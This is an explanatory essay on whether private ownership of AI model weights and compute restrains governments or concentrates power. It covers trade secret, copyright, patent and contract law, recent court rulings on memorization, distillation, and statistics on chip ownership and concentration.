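# Whether ownership of AI model weights and compute limits or concentrates power

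## Ownership, control and the two opposing claims

A small number of companies own the most capable AI models and most of the chips that train and run them. Governments that want AI for defense, intelligence or public services mostly buy it. This is a change for the United States. *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, recounts that the Pentagon used to build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production.

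Writers on law and politics disagree about how private ownership of AI model weights and compute affects the distribution of power. One camp holds that it restrains governments, because a government has to pay, persuade or sue an owner before it can use what the owner has. The other holds that it gives a few unelected people power over everybody else. Both claims cover weights and compute, which differ a good deal from each other.

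### Weights and compute

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection between units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output differs from the target. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the model does.

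Training a model produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense of hundreds of millions of dollars. Nevo and colleagues, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), make the slightly more cautious claim that in some cases, though not all, whoever acquires the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. That person would also need chips to run the model.

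Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run models, or the computing capacity these supply. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models at a given time (frontier models), need compute for both training and inference. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and broadest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some developers own these chips and others rent them. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests, and each request takes additional compute because the chips must calculate with the weights again. Inference has grown as developers have built models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

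Using a model therefore takes both its weights and the compute to run them.

A developer can keep a model's finished weights closed and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which carries customers' requests to the model and returns its outputs. It can publish the weights, making the model an open-weight model that anyone may download and run, or it can place a copy on machines that a partner or customer operates. Even when the weights stay closed, a rival can reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one.

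A person can copy model weights without depriving the developer of them, and a thousand people can run copies at once. Seizing a chip does deprive the previous holder of it, and each chip can do only so much work in an hour.

### Ownership, possession and control

Suppose a developer owns the weights of a frontier model, a cloud company owns the chips it runs on, and a government agency is the customer. The developer has separate legal rights to use the weights, exclude others from them, license them, earn from them and sell them. It can give up one of these rights and keep the rest. The agency's license lets it use the model, perhaps only for listed purposes, but not resell it or pass it on. The cloud company has similar rights over its chips and rents them out by the hour. One legal basis for excluding others from the weights is trade secret law, which protects valuable information as long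 as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Possession simply means having a copy. In this example, the cloud company possesses a working copy of weights that it does not own. A thief would too, but without agreeing to the owner's terms. Many safeguards are built into the weights or closely connected parts of the model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and an adversary with the file could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version.

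Control is the practical ability to decide what a model or a chip does, whether or not one legally owns or possesses it. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) describes an AI agent that runs on a person's own laptop under permissions that the vendor wrote and can revise. Stanger argues that the vendor still holds the power, even though the user has both the machine and the software.

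Shareholders in the developer own a stake in the company, and the company owns the weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Google and Amazon Web Services each hold 10% or more of its stock. Both sell cloud computing. Their shares alone do not give either company the right to copy Claude's weights or to decide who may use them.

### Who can stop a use

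Suppose the agency wants to run the model on bulk records about the country's own citizens, and the developer objects. Each party has some means of preventing that use of the model.

| Party | Owns | Means of stopping the use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights | Train the model to refuse; block requests, if it operates the service; enforce the contract; withhold the next version |
| Cloud company | The chips | Suspend or end the computing service |
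| Agency | Neither | Decline to make the request, or follow a law or order that forbids it |

How much control a developer has over the use of its model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic's work for the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) is an example. The department uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes the model's behavior, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. On Claude Gov, the second layer is only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. Anthropic cannot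 see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court found it a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Anthropic also does not directly see what the department does with the model.

The same court record includes a case in which the developer's limits did constrain the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The developer and the customer were again Anthropic and the federal government, but the limits took effect here because this agency had the version with stricter safeguards.

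Training is the only means of control that stays with a model file wherever it goes. A developer has to apply it before delivery, and it works imperfectly, since models can diverge from what their trainers intended. Customers can also check the result before using it. Anthropic told an appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). In September 2026, judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would build unwanted limits into Claude's design, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). So even a developer that has no control over a model after delivery may have considerable control over the next one it supplies.

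The cloud company can stop the objectionable use only by shutting off computing service that it operates, which also stops every other use on those machines. If the agency runs its copy on a closed network with its own hardware, the company can't do even that. Cloud companies also have influence in other ways. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon Web Services warned US officials of a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 before the government temporarily restricted access to the model. According to the article, control over the release of models is likely to end up divided among developers, cloud companies and governments.

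That episode also shows that a government can do more than buy AI services; it can stop other people from using them. In June 2026 Washington temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, writes Fried for the Hudson Institute, a think tank. A government can also act against the owner of the weights through the owners of the chips. In February 2026 the secretary of war said that military contractors would have to cut all commercial relations with Anthropic. *Clawed*, an essay on the dispute in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, observed that on a plain reading this would have left the company unable to rent cloud computing or buy chips.

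### The restraint claim

The restraint claim is that private ownership of weights and compute limits what governments can do with AI. Its defenders usually start from property in general. For Hyperdimensional, a decision about how to deploy a model is a decision about one's own property, and a government that pays for what it wants but lets the owner neither set terms nor walk away has abolished private property in principle. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, for whom people form governments in order to secure their lives, liberties and estates. On that view the burden of justification falls on the government whenever it interferes with the making or use of AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

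1. A government that wants to use frontier AI needs weights and compute, and private companies own them.
2. An owner may refuse to supply them, or may supply them on conditions.
3. A government that wants to override the owner has to pay, persuade, pass a law or win in court.
4. Those burdens prevent, delay or expose some uses that the government would otherwise have made of AI.
5. Therefore private ownership limits what governments can do with AI.

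The third premise relies on two legal ideas, eminent domain and just compensation. Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use against the owner's will. When the government uses this power, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay the owner just compensation, which courts generally measure by market value.

### The concentration claim

The concentration claim is that private ownership of weights and compute gives a few holders unaccountable power. Stanger describes frontier developers as centralized three times over, since the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure under it and revises at will the rules for who may use it. (In the example above, with its separate cloud company, the second of these powers lies elsewhere.) Users cannot take their accumulated history to a competitor, and they have no say in the rules. Stratechery's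 *Anthropic and Alignment* makes a narrower complaint about military use: Anthropic's position amounts to letting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide what its models may do, although nobody elected him and the public cannot remove him. In Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* the worry extends to engineers, whose choices about a model's limits write ideas of right and wrong use into the system and so do the work of regulation. The common argument can be put this way:

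1. A few companies own the weights of frontier models and much of the compute that runs them.
2. An owner decides who may use these things, for what purposes and at what price, and a developer also decides which values to train into its model.
3. Many people and institutions come to depend on frontier models and can neither build their own nor easily switch.
4. The owners do not answer to voters, and the limits that bind governments mostly do not bind them.
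5. Therefore private ownership gives a few holders unaccountable power over the public.

The fourth premise relies on the US state action doctrine, the rule that most constitutional rights bind governments and not private owners. Someone can sue under the First Amendment if a government agency silences them, but generally not if a company cuts off their access for the same words.

### Four combinations

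Both arguments depend on the owner's right to exclude others, but one is about excluding the government and the other is about excluding the public. An owner could logically have power over both, and some writers accept parts of each claim. Frazier, who wants strong property protection for AI, accepts that a few firms holding a growing share of scarce compute could become a problem by Locke's own standards. Hyperdimensional concedes that it does not sound right for a company to limit what the military does with technology, and adds that democratic control differs from government control.

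Anthropic's two restrictions on military use are the obvious example of ownership both restraining the state and concentrating private power. The company refused to license Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government could not change that by asking. But the company's management chose the two prohibitions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether a state is still sovereign if a private firm can do this, though a civil libertarian may well welcome the same refusal.

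An owner can also concentrate power without restraining the government. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has reportedly received clearance for classified Pentagon systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting*. If such a supplier accepts every lawful use the department requests, its ownership adds no limits beyond those already in the law, and it keeps its power over ordinary users. OpenAI is harder to place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the department shares the company's opposition to mass surveillance, so that limit has not yet been tested against a customer who objects to it. China has a similar arrangement on a national scale. The Cairo Review describes private AI companies that keep their owners and commercial business while the state steers them through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of compute.

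Ownership could restrain the government without concentrating power only if there were many owners, each able to refuse the government and none large enough to dominate the public. No frontier model is owned this way, but Stanger proposes a federation of small AI systems, each with a local steward, a fixed charter and a cap on its compute. Public libraries would host the first systems, and union locals, congregations and community foundations might host later ones. Union locals and congregations fit the description better than public libraries, which are usually part of local government.

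Open-weight models come closest to the last combination, in which ownership neither limits nor concentrates power. Once a developer has published the weights, any government, company or private citizen with the chips to run the model can do so without asking anyone. The developer may still hold legal rights in the weights, but in practice it can no longer keep people from using them. This holds only for the weights. Whoever owns the chips can still decide who trains the next model, so a developer that releases a model trained on compute nobody else can get has, in the words of *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it."

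## Property rights in model weights

An owner needs a legal right to stop a government or a rival from using its model weights. Neither American nor European law has one designed for this purpose. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, divides an AI system into parts and matches each with an older right: copyright covers code that people wrote, patents cover eligible methods, and trade secret law covers weights and datasets. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), an article from a French law firm, similarly finds that in Europe a trained model fits no single legal category and that trade secrecy protects the weights best.

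### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily work it out by proper means. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) counts model weights among the things that can qualify, since the law covers almost any kind of information, even pure mathematics. Law360's *Untangling the legal complexities of trade secrets and AI* (2024) points out that the law does not require a human creator. The weights of a closed frontier model should qualify easily if the developer has guarded them, because a competitor with the file could skip a very expensive training run.

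The owner can sue anyone who acquires the weights by improper means, such as theft, bribery or hacking, and anyone who uses or discloses them knowing they were acquired that way. This covers both an engineer who leaves with a copy and a company that buys the copy knowing it was taken. Courts can award damages and order the defendant to stop using or disclosing the weights.

Trade secret law permits independent discovery, so a company may train its own model to the same level of ability as a rival's, even if it set out to match that rival. The law also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works.

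The property right in a trade secret also ends once the information becomes public, unlike the right in a patent or copyright, as Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. If a thief posts the weights online and they spread, the developer can still sue the thief but has little legal recourse against the strangers running them.

### Copyright

Copyright would suit a developer better because it survives publication and would let the owner forbid anyone from copying the weights, however they obtained the file. But US copyright requires a human author, and developers don't write the weights themselves. They choose the training data and the method, and then an algorithm sets the billions of numbers.

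Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the US Copyright Office's reasoning about AI outputs to model weights. The Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work and actually formed its elements. It compares a person who prompts a model to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think that choosing data and a training method is at least as remote from the finished weights as writing a prompt is from a picture. Developers can sometimes edit a particular behavior by hand, but they leave most of the model to training. The human authorship rule looks secure for now, since the Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a challenge to it (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

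Another objection to copyright in weights is that they are functional. The US copyright statute excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The best reply for developers is an analogy to ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it. And in most of the cases where defendants escaped liability by arguing that what they copied was functional, they had copied one element of a program, such as its interface, whereas someone who takes weights copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text that programmers wrote, while weights are not a translation of anything. They also doubt that weights can be protected as a compilation of the training data. Developers mostly do not own that data, they gather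 and filter it by automated means, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The European Union does have one, but Dreyfus doubts that a trained model counts as a database.

All of this is a prediction about what courts would decide, and Henderson and Lemley limit it to "most cases." A developer planning to publish its weights would be unwise to rely on the exceptions.

### Patents

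A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention even if they arrived at it independently, which trade secret law cannot do. But it would cover a technique, such as a cheaper way of training a model, and not the weights themselves. Musser gives two conditions that rule out much AI research: the applicant must define the invention specifically, and it must not be an abstract idea, such as a description of a new algorithm or model architecture. The applicant also has to publish the invention, so a company must choose between patenting a method and keeping it secret.

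Musser adds that AI has advanced mainly through better data curation, management, accumulated know-how and large spending on computing. None of these is an invention that one could describe in a patent application. A developer may therefore patent several of its methods without any of those patents stopping a rival from building an equally good model.

### Contracts and license terms

A developer can use a contract to forbid anything the other party agrees not to do. Anthropic's ban on using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans was one such limit. But a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, so a thief who copies the weights hasn't breached it.

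Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers can reliably enforce standard terms of use, even against users who agreed to them. A license normally permits something the owner could otherwise forbid. If neither weights nor outputs have copyright protection, there may be nothing to license, and the developer must rely on contract alone. Federal copyright law can then override the contract through preemption, the doctrine that state law may not recreate rights Congress chose to withhold. Courts in different parts of the country apply this doctrine differently. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses that ban competition to be harder to enforce than clauses that ban harmful use. They found that, as of 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

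They do not regret this much, because they think broad terms discourage good-faith research and protect incumbents, and that legislatures rather than companies should decide which uses of AI to forbid. The last point is close to the objection to private rule-making in the concentration claim. They accept that developers will have fewer means of preventing misuse.

A negotiated contract with a government department is probably easier to enforce than terms posted on a website, since the department at least cannot deny that it agreed to the contract.

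### Training works inside the weights

Other people may also have rights that limit what an owner can do with its weights. Authors and publishers have argued that a model that memorized their works contains copies of them. If they are right, the developer may need their permission to keep or distribute the weights.

GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, won on this argument against OpenAI in Munich on November 11, 2025. The judges compared original song lyrics with what GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced in answer to simple prompts, and treated the match as proof of memorization. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), memorization is a reproduction because the model physically fixes the work and a user can make it perceptible again. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this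 holds even though the model stores probability values instead of plain text. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyze them automatically. The court accepted that the exception covers preparing training data but not the training itself (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the judges misunderstood the technology and that models learn statistical relationships without keeping copies that anyone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, also criticizes the ruling for stretching the meaning of "reproduction" and undermining the exception.

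The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose models generate music. GEMA had entered the lyrics, style and title of six songs into Suno's generator, with no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The results still contained recognizable elements of the originals, and the court ruled out coincidence, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno has said it will appeal.

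In November 2025, the photo agency Getty Images lost a related argument in London's High Court against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence pointed to servers outside the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Its remaining claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy," namely the model. The court accepted that an intangible file can be an infringing copy. But it held that the model was not one, because its weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

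The London ruling and the first Munich ruling are less opposed than *The Decoder* suggests. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Getty argued that the statute required only that making the model in the UK would have infringed its rights, and did not claim that the model contained copies of its photographs. GEMA had produced lyrics from the models, so it could argue that they contained copies. An English court faced with similar evidence might well decide differently than it did in Getty's case.

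The trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the legal point because it was novel and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it, according to the High Court's December 16 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

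The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In a non-binding opinion of November 3, 2026, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, one of the court's advocates general took the view that training involves reproducing works (Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). He thought the text and data mining exception generally permits this unless rights holders opt out, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. But he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In the United States, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyze whether weights are copies and addressed memorization only as a possible harm to the market for the works, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

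None of these rulings makes an author a part-owner of a model. GEMA cannot run GPT-4o, sell it or decide who else gets it. GEMA won the power to forbid certain acts with the file in Germany, and OpenAI could presumably lift that restriction by buying a license. That power still makes the model's owner answerable to somebody, which should be taken into account in any claim that ownership concentrates power.

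A win for Getty would burden some developers more than others. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects such a ruling to cover the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because its weights enter the UK, but presumably not the web version, which runs on servers abroad. A developer could then reduce its legal risk by keeping its weights on servers outside the UK and selling access to them.

### Copying as a form of taking

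Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not discover the copy for months, if ever. The developer loses exclusivity even if it never does, and most legal remedies depend on knowing whom to sue.

Model weights remain a trade secret if a thief runs the stolen copy in secret, but an American court order is unlikely to help much if the thief works for a foreign state. An insider is easier to identify and has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. Musser observes that because the industry relies on secrecy, it depends heavily on these agreements and on employment contracts.

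A government can also copy weights without closing the company or replacing its managers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, so it gives owners little protection against an agency acting under valid legal authority, though the Constitution may require the agency to pay. This is a problem for the restraint claim, which assumes that a government has to come back to the owner for permission. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policies or finances. That seems right for the copied model, as long as the government has chips to run it. But to produce a successor, the government would still need the developer's staff or equally good people of its own.

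In practice, the right to exclude others from model weights depends on security as much as on law. Trade secret law protects only owners who have taken reasonable measures to keep their information secret. Dreyfus lists access controls, confidentiality clauses and internal procedures as the measures an owner needs. A developer that neglects them is more likely to have its weights copied and less likely to win a lawsuit afterwards. Each copy placed with a cloud partner or a customer adds another set of machines and employees to secure.

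### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, lets a rival capture part of that model's value without access to its weights. The student's weights differ from the original's, but it reproduces much of the behavior that the rival's prompts elicited. Musser notes that training a student can cost far less than building the original model. The rival can then keep the student's weights as its own trade secret and sell to customers whom the first developer turned away.

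It is unsettled whether distillation is lawful in the United States. Paying for public access to a model and studying its answers looks much like buying a product and taking it apart. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that the trade secret statute treats reverse engineering as proper. The law firm also gives the opposing argument that reverse engineering ordinarily targets a finished product, whereas distillation extracts the underlying learned representations, on which the developer spent billions of dollars of computing. The expense seems a weak ground, since people may reverse engineer expensive products too. A developer would have a better case against a rival that opened accounts under false names, because the statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

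Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers do not own the copyright in their models' outputs, and that if anyone does, it is probably the user. Contracts often forbid using those outputs to train a competing model, but Henderson and Lemley consider such anti-competitive terms the most vulnerable to legal challenge.

The remaining defenses are technical, such as limiting customers' queries and closing suspicious accounts. A developer that sells widely cannot tighten these far without losing customers. The power from owning closed weights is therefore less durable than it looks, at least against rivals that have enough compute to train a student model on the developer's outputs and will accept a less advanced model.

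### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up trade secret protection for them. It keeps any patents on its methods, any copyright a court might recognize, and the terms of its license.

Open-weight licenses typically let people download, run and modify the model, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley. But they may restrict commercial use, prohibit listed purposes, cap the volume of use or require the developer's branding. Some licenses forbid using the model or its outputs to train a competing model. In its Llama 3 license, Meta claims ownership of the Llama materials but lets users own the modifications they make.

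Public officials have tended to take such licenses seriously. When a US agency asked how open models affect equity, Meta pointed to the use policy for Llama 2, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. California's AI Transparency Act requires some license terms of this kind. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers against relying on such terms before courts have tested them. If the weights have no copyright, someone who breaks the license has at most broken a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have entered into one. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. A large company with auditors and a reputation to protect will probably follow the license anyway, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group has much less reason to.

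## Ownership of chips and data centers

An intelligence agency or a criminal group that ignores a model's license still needs chips to run the model. Large numbers of chips are much harder to obtain unnoticed than a file of weights, so compute may give governments and private owners more control over AI than weights do.

### Why compute is easier to own than weights

Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of this argument in 2024. Compute is physical, so its owner can exclude people by locking a building or closing an account. People can count chips, and they can detect large clusters because these use a great deal of electricity. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so anyone who wants to control the supply only has to control those companies.

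*AI Chip Owners*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the world's stock of AI chips from chip vendors' revenue. It then uses company filings, press reports and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among buyers. To compare different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure doesn't account for differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

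Electricity use is another way to estimate how many chips a company uses. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. That corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Nobody can estimate the number of copies of a weights file from revenue or electricity bills.

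These estimates miss smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist, cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, with a wide margin of error. Epoch doubts that smuggling reaches the millions of chips needed to significantly narrow the gap with American companies.

A government that seizes a data center gets the chips inside it, but the advantage fades quickly without a continuing supply of new chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, a government that seized a tenth of all AI compute and acquired no more would hold only about a thirtieth a year later.

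### Who can cut off whom

A frontier model reaches its users through a chain of companies, and each company can refuse to supply the next.

| Step | Examples | Can cut off | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packager | TSMC in Taiwan | Chip designers | Declining to make or package their chips |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Cloud companies and other buyers | Refusing to sell, or serving others first |
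| Cloud owner | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Developers | Ending, shrinking or repricing the service, where the contract allows |
| Developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Users | Closing accounts or withholding the next model |

Foundries and chip designers also depend on suppliers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and engineers need specialized software to design chips. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on certain high-bandwidth memory and clarified its rules on the software keys that unlock chip design tools.

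Some companies operate at several steps of the supply chain. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents it owns. This makes Google much less dependent on Nvidia, though it still needs a foundry to manufacture its chips.

Sellers also depend on their buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, as Epoch AI notes. In most circumstances, Nvidia could legally refuse to sell to one of them, but it would lose a large part of its business and give that customer a strong reason to design its own chips.

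Developers sometimes reach users through a cloud company. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 through their cloud marketplaces, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They collect customers' payments and keep about 16 cents of each dollar. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may lack operational control over the chips and be unable to move them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

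### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, vendors had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, owned 71% of that total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 25%. Meta held roughly 10%, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

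All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for the claim that two countries control about 90% of the compute for frontier systems. On Epoch's figures, the two countries' shares are very unequal. Epoch counts compute by the owner's home country, not the chips' location. American companies often build data centers abroad, where another government can physically access the buildings, and Chinese companies rent computing capacity outside China.

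The largest clusters are each big enough to matter. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 in its two Colossus data centers in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. It was also aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million.

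In these statistics, Epoch assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria. Outside investors or data center developers may own part of a cluster through a joint venture. A company may also have pledged a data center as collateral for a loan, which could give the lenders a claim on the chips if the company stops repaying it.

### Concentration among owners and users

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

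H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are measured in percent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

Epoch's figures for Google's and Meta's shares contribute 25² + 10² = 725 to the index for owners. That leaves 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. These three add 3 × 12² = 432 if they are equal in size, and at most 25² + 11² = 746 if one is as large as Google and another has the rest. Many smaller owners share the remaining 29% of the world's compute and probably add less than 100. The index for owners is therefore roughly 1,200 to 1,600, equivalent to six to eight equal owners.

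For users, Epoch has estimates for five frontier developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

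The squares add up to about 2,220, equivalent to four or five developers of equal size. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose range runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Using the top of that range for Google DeepMind and leaving the other estimates unchanged raises the index only to about 2,450.

The two calculations cover different markets, so they are not evidence that use is more concentrated than ownership. The figure for users covers only five developers. If the figure for owners covered only the five hyperscalers, it would be about 2,300 to 2,900, slightly above the figure for users.

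The five developers' shares of the world's AI compute add only about 200 to 330 points to the index, depending on whether the total includes all chips sold or only those probably in operation. Nobody has published shares for the other users. The index for users would come near the one for owners only if these others included some very large ones, such as two companies each using a fifth of the world's compute. Epoch guesses that the rest of the compute instead goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. So the use of compute is probably less concentrated than its ownership overall, and about as concentrated at the frontier.

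This may not last. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, so that they use about 80% within five years. Epoch calls the illustration naive, and such growth would eventually run into the limits of chip production.

The index also treats every company as independent, but Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute. Counting Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a single user would raise the index for the five developers from about 2,220 to 3,220. That would overstate Google's influence, since a minority shareholder does not decide what Anthropic trains, but counting them separately probably understates it.

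### Leases and purchase commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for almost half of the compute used by the five developers, but they owned very little of it. The two main ways to get compute without buying chips are cloud contracts, in which the provider runs the machines and sells their output, and equipment leases, in which the developer uses particular machines for a fixed term while someone else owns them. Both usually involve long commitments, because a cloud company will hesitate to spend billions on a data center without a customer who has promised to pay for it.

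Anthropic described its commitments in a confidential prospectus for its planned stock market listing. It expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Five of the six deals had known terms for ending them:

| Supplier | Amount | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
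| Amazon | $110 billion by April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Neither side can cancel, except after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |

AMD, the sixth partner, agreed to supply capacity worth more than $20 billion and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom come to about $414 billion, which matches its statement that, for about 80% of the total, it either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

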